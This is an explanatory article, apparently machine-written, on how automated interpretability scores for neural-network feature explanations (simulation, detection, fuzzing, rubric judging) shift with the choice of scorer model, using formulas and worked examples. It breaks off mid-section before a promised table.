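# How automated feature explanation scores depend on the scorer model

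## What is a feature explanation score, and what does the scorer model do?

A feature explanation score measures how well a short written description of part of a neural network predicts when that part becomes active. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, compute these scores automatically because a large network has millions of parts, too many to check by hand. One language model writes the description, and a scorer model, often the same one, tests it. The score therefore depends on both the quality of the description and how the scorer interprets and applies it.

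### Neurons, features and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, the network computes long lists of numbers for each token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value on a given token is its activation. A few neurons follow an obvious pattern in the text, but most are active in several unrelated kinds of context, so any one-sentence description of them is wrong in some contexts.

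Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active units out of many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one token, unit $i$ of the SAE has the activation

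$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where the weights $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}$ and the offset $b^{enc}_i$ come from training and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The SAE then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up one fixed direction per unit, each multiplied by that unit's activation. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises activation, so almost every $f_i$ is zero on any given token. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million units, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One of them responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

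A feature, such as a neuron or an SAE unit, is a number computed inside a network that one tries to describe in words. Anyone who can run the network can measure a feature's activation on every token of any text. Most explanation scores treat these measurements as the correct answers.

### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths. They then asked an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) for an explanation, which is a concise description of what the excerpts had in common.

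The explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer gets. For one feature, the most strongly activating excerpts led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the feature's whole range of activation led to a wider explanation that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Depending on the test, the wider explanation correctly matched the feature's activity in 93% to 95% of cases, and the narrow one in 74% to 80%.

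Those percentages come from the scorer. It receives the explanation and a new set of texts, only some of which activate the feature, and uses the explanation to predict which texts, or which tokens, activate it. A short program then compares the predictions with the real activations. The scorer has no access to the network or to the excerpts behind the explanation, so it relies only on the one-sentence explanation and its own understanding of language. A wrong prediction may be due to the explanation or the scorer, and the score alone doesn't show which.

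The explainer should not have seen the new texts, but sometimes it has. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, built test sets with delphi, the code library that Paulo and colleagues released, and found that the explainer had also seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

### Simulation: predicting the activation of every token

The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, and then to test those explanations (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most.

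As the scorer, GPT-4 acted as a simulator, predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The prompt began with completed examples for other neurons to show the format. It then gave the explanation and a text with one token per line, each followed by a blank for a whole number from 0 to 10.

The prediction is not simply the number the simulator would write in the blank. At any point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The read-out takes the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "10", rescales them so that they sum to one, and averages the levels:

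$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

Here $p_t(k)$ is the rescaled probability of level $k$ at token $t$. A simulator that assigns 60% probability to level 10 and 40% to level 0 predicts 6, even though it assigns no probability to level 6. Two simulators that both rate level 10 most likely can make quite different predictions if one spreads its probability more widely.

A single pass over the prompt gives the probabilities at every blank, without the simulator having to generate any text. But this requires the model's provider to disclose the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of leading closed models did not. The alternative is a separate prompt for each token, which they estimate costs about five times as much.

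The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$, over all tokens of all the test texts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged. A simulator that never predicts above 3 can therefore still score 1, provided that its predictions rise and fall in proportion to the activations.

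Bills and colleagues' gold standard was a test in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside the running network and measured how much the network's output changed. This test was more demanding than correlation, so they used correlation instead, which turned out to be a reasonable proxy. They also had to choose which texts to score on. Neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. A common choice since then has been a "top-and-random" set, which mixes strongly activating texts with random ones.

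OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most of the scores were low, and Chen finds an average simulation score of 0.160 on a sample of 400 neurons. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest activity "according to GPT-4". The qualifier is needed because the count would probably have been different with another simulator.

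### One explanation, two simulators

A small example shows how this can happen. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop' in phrases like 'won't stop'", and the test text is "They won't stop until Friday", with each word as one token. Two simulators read the same explanation and make these predictions:

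| | They | won't | stop | until | Friday | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulator 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Simulator 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

Simulator 1 predicts nine tenths of the real activation everywhere, so its correlation is 1. For simulator 2, the average real activation is 2 and the average prediction is 3. The products of the deviations from those averages sum to 60, and the squared deviations sum to 80 for the real activations and 72 for the predictions, so the correlation is $60/\sqrt{80 \times 72}$, or about 0.79.

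The explanation, the text and the activations are all the same. The difference comes entirely from the 6 on "won't", which is not clearly a mistake, because the explanation mentions "won't" and a reader could reasonably think the whole phrase activates the feature.

### Detection and fuzzing: yes-or-no tests

Later work largely replaced simulation with cheaper tests in which the scorer only answers yes or no. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 70B as the scorer, costs about $3,600 with single-pass simulation, $676 with fuzzing and $588 with detection.

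Another reason besides cost was that an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should be treated as a classifier that separates activating texts from the rest. When EleutherAI introduced the two tests in July 2024, it made the related criticism that simulation scores broad explanations too highly. If the explanation of the feature above were just "the word 'stop'", a simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still achieve a high correlation, even though the feature is inactive on most uses of the word.

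In detection, the scorer sees the explanation and a batch of whole texts in random order, with no tokens marked. Paulo and colleagues use batches of five. For each text, the scorer returns 1 if the text fits the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is right if it matches whether the feature was active anywhere in the text. On "They won't stop until Friday", both of the simulators above would answer 1 and be right. The 6 on "won't" has no effect, because the scorer doesn't have to identify which token is active.

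The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of activating texts, and $TP$ is how many of them the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of non-activating texts, and $TN$ is how many of them it rejects. Averaging the two rates keeps an unbalanced test set from inflating the score. EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts for each feature, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

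Some papers, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report AUC instead of balanced accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Chance is 0.5 on both measures, but a detection score of 0.75 in AUC is not the same result as 0.75 in balanced accuracy.

Fuzzing, unlike detection, asks the scorer about specific tokens. Each text has some tokens between markers, and the scorer decides whether the explanation describes those tokens. Paulo and colleagues instruct the scorer to accept a text only if every marked token fits. If "stop" is marked in the example sentence, both simulators would presumably accept the text. If "won't" is marked, simulator 1 should reject it, but simulator 2, which predicted a 6 for that token, might accept or reject it. Fuzzing can therefore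 reveal the disagreement that detection misses, but only if the test marks "won't".

Fuzzing scores have differed in where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI originally marked inactive tokens in some texts that did activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, defines its fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, with random marks in texts that do not activate the feature at all. That is probably an easier test, since a scorer can often reject such a text on its topic alone. Both scores are balanced accuracy.

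Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are not directly comparable. When Paulo and colleagues paired features with random explanations, the median scores were 0.51 for detection, 0.51 for fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation. For real explanations, with Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer, the medians were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.29. A simulation score of 0.29 therefore does not indicate that an explanation has failed.

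The tests also don't always favour the same explanations, even with the same scorer. Across 800 explanations, the Spearman correlation (which compares only rankings) was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but 0.44 between detection and simulation. An explanation describing web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a marked link as a link, but 0.19 in simulation, where it had to work out which parts of the address were active. Another explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, which is below chance. It fits the marked verbs, but such verbs appear in nearly any text.

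### Rubric judging

A scorer can also act as a judge, directly rating how well a feature's description matches the text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues wrote a rubric for this and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it to roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. They picked features with straightforward interpretations to make the ratings more reliable, and checked a number of them by hand. One example of such a rubric is the four-step scale that Paulo and colleagues gave to human raters, which ranged from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens.

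Judging is still in use. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate a feature and returns a description, a category and a score, and the average score over 100 features becomes the SAE's interpretability score. GPT-4o therefore explains the feature and judges it in the same reply, using the same texts for both. The paper also checks GPT-4o's ratings against those of human annotators. This check is needed because plain rubric judging takes the rating itself as the result, so a lenient judge produces a higher score without any test against the data. Simulation, detection and fuzzing instead test the scorer's answers against the feature's real activations.

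To compute a metric called purity, van der Ben and colleagues have a scorer label texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit the explanation, then check whether the texts with the strongest activations have the high labels. This compares the labels with the feature's actual activations, though the labels still come from the scorer.

### Level and order

Suppose three features, A, B and C, score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 with one scorer. A weaker scorer might give them 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. The ranking is the same, but only A now passes a cut-off of 0.5, whereas A and B both passed before. A third scorer might give 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40. This ranks B above A but gives the same average as the first scorer, so a paper that reported only averages would not show the change.

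Changing the scorer can shift the level of the scores, change their order, or both. A shift in level is a problem for anyone who compares scores from different papers, or who counts the features that score above 0.8, as OpenAI did. Someone who wants to pick out the best-explained features, choose between two explanations of one feature, or decide which explainer or SAE is better can accept a shift in level as long as all the scores shift together.

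## Why can two scorers give the same explanation different scores?

An explanation's score, $S(e, s, T)$, depends on the explanation $e$, the scorer $s$ and the test items $T$, which are the test texts together with the feature's real activations on them. Two scorers disagree about an explanation when they give it different scores on the same test items.

The condition on $T$ matters because new test texts can change the scores even when the scorer stays the same. van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash, a Google model, as the scorer throughout and redrew the activating examples at random. In simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict. For simulation on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores. A study that changes both the scorer and the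 texts can't show that the scorer caused the difference in scores.

When two scorers receive the same explanation and texts, any difference in their scores must come from how each scorer uses the explanation to produce its answers, or from how the program turns those answers into numbers.

### Finding the exact token

A simulator can interpret an explanation correctly and still predict the activation on the wrong token. In "They won't stop until Friday", the feature is active only on "stop", so a simulator that predicted 9 on "until" and 0 elsewhere would score −0.25. Its detection answer would still be correct, since the text does activate the feature.

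Some features in Paulo and colleagues' appendix show how much simulation depends on this skill. The explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation with Llama 70B as the scorer both times, so that gap comes from the task, not the scorer. Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored only 0.04 in simulation. In one text, Llama predicted activity on "waited" and the "to" of "to speak", but missed the real activation in "to close down".

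The same explanation scored 0.74 in embedding scoring, where a small encoder model converts the explanation and each text into lists of numbers. The score measures how well the similarity between these lists separates activating from non-activating texts. The encoder only had to detect that the activating texts mentioned motion. The result was reversed for a feature active on the word "plus", whose explanation scored 0.73 in simulation and 0.43 in embedding scoring. That explanation was about conjunctions and additional information, which was enough for Llama to pick out "plus", but a sentence about installation costs, taken as a whole, doesn't resemble it. Embedding scoring changes both the model and the task, so these two cases don't isolate the effect of either.

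Scorers differ in how well they locate tokens, so changing the scorer can affect simulation scores more than scores on the yes-or-no tests. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B gave the same explanations similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher. Chen isolated this skill using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev normally gets one question per token, and the question includes the token. When Chen gave only the token's position number, the average simulation score fell from about 0.50 to 0.34. The explanation and passage stayed the same, so the drop came from Jev having to find each token by its number.

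### Strict and lenient readings

Explanations are short, and most don't specify how literally to take them. One worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompts uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A strict scorer would accept only tight ends, while a lenient one would accept any position. The prompts don't make clear which reading is correct. In the detection prompt, the example answer excludes a text about a "defensive end" but includes one about a "tackle" and a "guard". In the fuzzing prompt, it includes "running backs".

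Current models fill such gaps in quite different ways. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% across all models and prompts, but the models made different kinds of errors. On the 124 answers that nearly all the judges classified alike, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Each made few errors on these answers, however, and the answers came from another Gemini model, which may explain some of Gemini's leniency. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the model gave different verdicts 36.5% of the time.

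In detection, the scorer judges whether a text fits a short description, which is similar to checking an exam answer. I expect more ambiguity in detection, since an explanation is usually much vaguer than a correct answer.

The prompt also affects strictness. With Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were too lenient, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Two papers that use the same scorer with different prompts may therefore differ in strictness, just as two papers with different scorers may.

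### Answers that don't come from the explanation

A scorer can correctly predict where a feature is active without relying on the explanation. If a passage has one striking word among ordinary ones, for example, that word is a reasonable guess. A scorer that guesses well will give higher scores than one that guesses poorly, whether the explanation is good or bad.

Sometimes a scorer can get the right answer from the test items without using the explanation. Chen examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the site had cropped the text around that token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had scored these features averaged 0.838.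 Chen had to rebuild the marks from the code because Neuronpedia does not store them. The language models probably weren't using this rule, since they rarely followed it on the items where it gives the wrong answer (about 16 per model). But a small model that Chen trained on the same kind of cropped text without explanations reached 83% of the score of an identical model trained with them.

The usual check is a shuffled-explanation control, which gives each feature another feature's explanation and scores it again. The score that remains is what the scorer can get without the right explanation. On the cropped texts, the small model trained with explanations kept 31% of its score under this control, and Jev kept 6%. On texts that Chen cut at random positions, guessing contributed little even for Llama 3.1 8B, a modest open model, which scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with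 shuffled ones.

### Format, tokenisation and read-out

Other differences in score have little to do with how well the scorer understands the explanation. Paulo and colleagues' detection and fuzzing prompts require the scorer to reply with only a Python list of 1s and 0s. A scorer may return four answers for a batch of five texts, or add a comment that the program can't process. The explanation's score then depends on whether the program drops the batch, counts it as wrong or treats every answer in it as "no". Small models make these errors more often. Software can prevent many of them by restricting what the model can write, as EleutherAI did for simulation.

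Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, causes problems because the scorer and the network under study may split the same text differently. If the network splits a surname into three tokens and the feature is active on the last, the simulator has to predict the activation of a fragment such as "owski", which its own tokenisation may divide at another point. In the original simulation procedure from Bills and colleagues, a line break could merge with the token after it, and the program then entered a prediction of 0 regardless of the explanation. Chen had a related problem after joining stored snippets as text and splitting them into tokens again, which left garbled characters in 359 of the 392 resulting passages. Detection is less affected because the scorer reads ordinary text and gives one answer for the whole passage.

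The read-out is the step that turns the scorer's output into a prediction. The simulator that predicted 6 by splitting its probability between levels 10 and 0 would most likely write "10" if asked for an answer. The probabilities of closed models are often unavailable, so comparing an open scorer with a closed one may change the read-out as well as the model.

Reading the probabilities can also fail. Chen ran Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator and at first looked only at the 20 most likely tokens at each blank. In 21 of 100 texts, at least one blank had no number from 0 to 10 among those 20, which made the whole text unusable. When Chen looked at the 100 most likely tokens, only 88 of 11,590 texts failed, and Chen dropped them. Entering zeros instead would have produced different scores from the same model.

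The number of answer options also affects the score. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Jev's average simulation score was 0.197 with ten levels and about 0.02 lower with two. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the 0, 1 and 2 labels of the purity metric, and the program discards every text labelled 1. Two scorers with the same doubts can therefore give an explanation different scores, because one that labels doubtful texts 1 is tested only on the clear texts, while one that chooses 0 or 2 is also tested on the doubtful ones.

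### What a correlation ignores

Two simulators give an explanation the same simulation score if their predictions differ only by an added constant or a constant positive factor. The score is a Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average prediction from every prediction and so cancels any constant that a simulator adds to all tokens. It then divides by the spread of the predictions, which cancels the factor.

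Errors that vary from token to token can lower the score. In the five-word sentence above, the real activations are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The predictions 3, 3, 10, 3, 3 score 1 because the excess is the same on every inactive token. The predictions 0, 3, 10, 3, 0 score only 0.93, even though they are closer to the real activations. Even a distortion that keeps every token in the right order can lower the score. As Chen points out, activations of 0, 1, 2 and predictions of 0, 1, 4 have a correlation of 0.961. The score pools all the test texts, so an excess that is constant within one text but absent from another can also lower it.

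Scorers with similar correlations can still differ greatly in how harshly they grade. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve models as graders of Portuguese-language essays from a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The correlation that researchers commonly use to select such judges was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve, but Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more generous than human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. On a set of English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

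If a scorer rated every token lower by the same amount, its simulation score would not change. The same harshness does affect detection and fuzzing scores, because yes-or-no answers depend on a threshold, and a scorer that rates every text slightly lower will answer "yes" less often.

### Hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe a scorer's yes-or-no answers for a given explanation. The hit rate $h$ is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of non-activating texts that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is then

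$$S = \frac{h + 1 - f}{2}$$

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* takes an explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on "all and only" the texts that fit it. Both rates matter on this reading, because a low hit rate is evidence against "all" and a high false-alarm rate is evidence against "only".

A more lenient scorer usually has a higher $h$ and a higher $f$. The score changes by half the difference between the two increases, so leniency raises an explanation's score if $h$ rises more than $f$ and lowers it if $f$ rises more. The effect depends on how broad the explanation is. If it is narrow, a strict scorer misses many activating texts, so a more lenient one can add many hits with few false alarms. If it is broad, even a strict scorer catches most of the activating texts, and leniency mainly adds false alarms.

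Reporting AUC instead of balanced accuracy helps only if the scorer gives graded ratings. AUC then depends on how the ratings order the texts, not on a threshold. With yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy, $(h + 1 - f)/2$.

### A reversal with invented numbers

Suppose a feature is active when someone refuses to stop, as in "won't stop", "can't quit" or "never gave up". The narrow explanation is "the word 'stop' after 'won't' or 'can't'", and the broad one is "words about stopping". The rates below are invented.

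| Scorer | Explanation | Hit rate $h$ | False-alarm rate $f$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Narrow | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Strict | Broad | 0.80 | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| Lenient | Narrow | 0.80 | 0.06 | **0.87** |
| Lenient | Broad | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The strict scorer reads the narrow explanation literally and misses half the activating texts because it rejects "can't quit" and "never gave up". The lenient scorer accepts these phrases as close enough. Its hit rate is 0.30 higher than the strict scorer's and its false-alarm rate only 0.04 higher, so its score is 0.13 higher. Under the broad explanation, the lenient scorer also accepts texts about bus stops, pauses and deadlines. Its hit rate is 0.15 higher than the strict scorer's, but its false-alarm rate is 0.25 higher, so its score is 0.05 lower. The broad explanation scores higher with the strict scorer and the narrow one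 with the lenient scorer, though neither scorer has made an obvious mistake.

The two scorers still rank the explanations in opposite orders, and by a wider margin, when the two rates are combined as in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026). That paper uses the harmonic mean of $h$ and $1 - f$, which penalises an imbalance between them and gives zero to a scorer that always says "yes". With the rates in the table, the strict scorer would give 0.66 to the narrow explanation and 0.80 to the broad one, and the lenient scorer would give 0.86 and 0.70.

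The example assumes that leniency affects some texts more than others, and some evidence from a neighbouring field supports this. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge whether items were safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Nearly every verdict that changed went from unsafe to safe, as expected. Gemini Flash changed its verdict on 50% of the ambiguous items but only 30% of the clear ones, while Claude Haiku changed its verdict on 34% and 31%. The lenient rubric therefore affected some items more than others, and the size of the difference depended on the model.

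### When the order survives

A change of scorer leaves the order of a set of explanations intact exactly when it moves all their scores by the same increasing function. That is, there must be one increasing function $g$ with

$$S(e, s_2, T) = g\big(S(e, s_1, T)\big)$$

for every explanation $e$ in the set. No such function exists for the invented example, because $g$ would have to turn 0.74 into 0.87 and the higher score of 0.80 into 0.75. The same condition applies to ranking features, except that each feature then comes with its own explanation and test texts.

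Plain carelessness satisfies the condition. Suppose a second scorer agrees with the first except that it answers at random on a fraction $q$ of the texts. Its expected score is

$$S_2 = (1 - q)\,S_1 + \frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.2$, scores of 0.80 and 0.74 become 0.74 and about 0.69. Both move towards 0.5 and closer together but keep their order, although chance variation in a small test can change it. Format failures have a similar effect if they are equally common for every explanation. If the program treats a fraction $q$ of answers as "no", the formula is the same, and if it counts them as errors, the score is $(1 - q)\,S_1$.

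Changing the scorer can change the order of the scores when the scorer's effect depends on the explanation's wording or the type of feature. Format failures may be more common with long explanations, or with texts full of brackets and quotation marks. A scorer that is poor at locating tokens will lower simulation scores more for features active on one part of a web address than for features active on a single distinctive word. A scorer that doesn't know a programming language or a branch of medicine will do badly on features related to it and normally on the rest. Even a single scorer can react strongly to wording. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer, stable differences between features accounted for 82% to 93% of the variance in detection scores, but only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores.

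Paulo and colleagues' results indirectly test whether a real change of scorer keeps features in the same order. For 100 features, they computed simulation scores with both Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each set with the same fuzzing scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.69 with Llama as the simulator and 0.75 with Claude. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it would not have changed if Claude's scores had put the features in the same order as Llama's. Some features must have changed places, but the size of the difference doesn't show how many.

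Comparisons between methods carry the same risk if one method tends to produce narrower explanations. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.73 for the narrower explanations, which were generated from only the strongest activating examples, and 0.77 for explanations generated from the whole range of activation. A more lenient scorer might accept more of the weakly activating texts under the narrow explanations, shrinking or even reversing the gap.

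## How much do scores rise with a larger scorer?

A larger scorer usually gives the same explanations higher scores, but the gain depends on the test. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) with Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion) as the scorer, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and the median simulation score from 0.26 to 0.29. Switching from Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised only the simulation score.

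Bills and colleagues tested simulators of different sizes in 2023, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, simulation quality improved with size but did not reach human performance. Scores also depended on the explainer and the network under study. Bills and colleagues found that more capable explainers raised the average score, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human ones. Scores fell steeply as the network under study got larger.

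### Three scorers, the same explanations

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. Each cell below has the median score over the features, followed by the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
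| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

Only the two Llama models allow a fair comparison of size, because they belong to the same family and generation. Claude was trained differently, and its size is not public. Paulo and colleagues also developed their prompts with Llama 70B, which may put Claude at a disadvantage.

Chance is 0.5 for fuzzing and detection but 0 for simulation, so the raw differences can mislead. The median fuzzing score is 0.20 above chance with the 8B scorer and 0.26 above with the 70B scorer, a gain of 30%. The same calculation gives 20% for detection and about 12% for simulation. Simulation looks the most sensitive to the scorer only because its score rises another 14% with Claude, while the other two stop rising. Simulation scores are low even with Claude. The square of the median correlation, which is the share of variance that a straight-line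 fit accounts for, rises from 7% with Llama 8B to 11% with Claude.

The simulation figures cover only 100 features, and their reported interquartile ranges are surprisingly narrow. A range of 0.28 to 0.32 means that half the features scored within 0.04 of each other, yet the individual features the paper discusses scored 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The ranges may be confidence intervals for the median that were mislabeled in the table.

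Claude's median detection score is 0.02 lower than Llama 70B's, which could be chance. Claude's scores are also more spread out. Its lower quartile is 0.05 lower and its upper quartile is 0.02 higher, so it separated well-explained from badly explained features more sharply. A stricter reading of vague explanations would produce this pattern, though the medians and quartiles can't confirm it. Fewer random mistakes alone would have raised every score above 0.5.

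### Why the yes-or-no tests level off

Paulo and colleagues say a better model has more to gain on simulation because it is the more complex task. In detection, a scorer stops improving once it applies the explanation as written, because the remaining errors come from the explanation itself.

The feature that is active on "stop" after "won't" has the explanation "the word 'stop'". If 20 of 100 non-activating texts mention a bus stop or a full stop, a scorer that follows the explanation perfectly accepts those 20 along with all the activating texts, so its balanced accuracy is $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90$. A small scorer may get less than that because it overlooks the word or misreads the instructions. A much larger scorer can't get more unless it ignores the explanation and guesses what the feature really does.

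Simulation scores also have a ceiling, but models are further from it. For a text of 32 tokens, the scorer gives one answer in detection, whereas in simulation it rates each of the 32 tokens on a scale. A model that picks the right texts can still improve its simulation score by picking the right tokens, and then by predicting their relative activation strengths.

It would be natural to conclude that better simulators gain by finding the right token. That isn't always so, as a formula in Chen's paper makes clear. It splits the simulation score into two parts:

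$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)} \;+\; r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between texts rather than within them, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations of each token from its text's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted text averages. The first term of the sum is higher when the simulator finds the right tokens within a text. The second is higher when it identifies which texts are active, which is what detection tests.

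A predictor that assigned every token the average activation of its text would score exactly $\eta$. On Chen's sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, with OpenAI's top-and-random texts, such a predictor averages 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 and 0.197 for Jev. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 comes from the part of the score that reflects telling active texts from inactive ones, although the test is meant to measure predictions about individual tokens. Splitting the scores of Claude and Llama 70B in the same way would show where Claude's extra 0.04 comes from.

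Embedding scoring, in which an encoder compares the explanation with each text as a whole, seems to level off even earlier. Paulo and colleagues tried an encoder with 7 billion parameters and found no significant improvement over one with 400 million. They kept the smaller one because it was faster, which let them test each explanation on more texts. This early plateau fits the account above, since the encoder doesn't have to locate any token. In an earlier version of the paper, embedding scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with detection scores and only 0.33 with simulation scores. But Paulo and colleagues considered the approach under-investigated, and a comparison of two encoders is limited evidence.

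### A row that appears twice

The fuzzing and detection scores for Llama 8B as the scorer need a closer look, because they are identical to the scores for its explanations in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of explainers. Both sets are 0.70 (0.60–0.81) for fuzzing and 0.70 (0.59–0.81) for detection. The simulation medians also match, at 0.26, but the ranges differ slightly.

Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce six identical numbers, so either one row in the paper's tables is a copy of the other, or both come from a single run in which Llama 8B both wrote and scored the explanations. The final tables alone therefore can't separate the effect of a small scorer from that of a small explainer.

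The earlier version of the paper has a row for explanations that Llama 70B wrote and Llama 8B scored. Their median score is 0.69 for both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 when Llama 70B both wrote and scored them. According to the text, a small scorer lowers scores about as much as a small explainer does. So the larger scorer raises the median by 0.05 to 0.07 on these yes-or-no tests, whichever row in the final version is wrong.

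In the earlier row, Llama 8B's fuzzing scores resemble those of a copy of Llama 70B that answered at random on about a quarter of the texts. Random answers on 27% of the texts would lower Llama 70B's median from 0.76 to 0.69 and its quartiles from 0.67 and 0.86 to 0.62 and 0.76. Llama 8B's measured median was 0.69, with quartiles of 0.61 and 0.77. This similarity doesn't prove that the two scorers ranked the features in the same order, since many features could have changed places without altering the quartiles.

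The repeated row doesn't fit this explanation. Random mistakes would have narrowed its fuzzing range, but that range, 0.60 to 0.81, is wider than Llama 70B's. My guess is that the row belongs in the table of explainers and was copied by mistake.

### Is the effect large?

The 0.06 effect of changing the scorer is small compared with the differences between individual features. With Llama 70B as the scorer, the middle half of the features spans 0.19 in fuzzing, about three times as much. But researchers mostly use average scores to compare explainers, SAEs and prompts, and those differences are small, so 0.06 matters more there. The next table compares them using the medians in Paulo and colleagues' final version.

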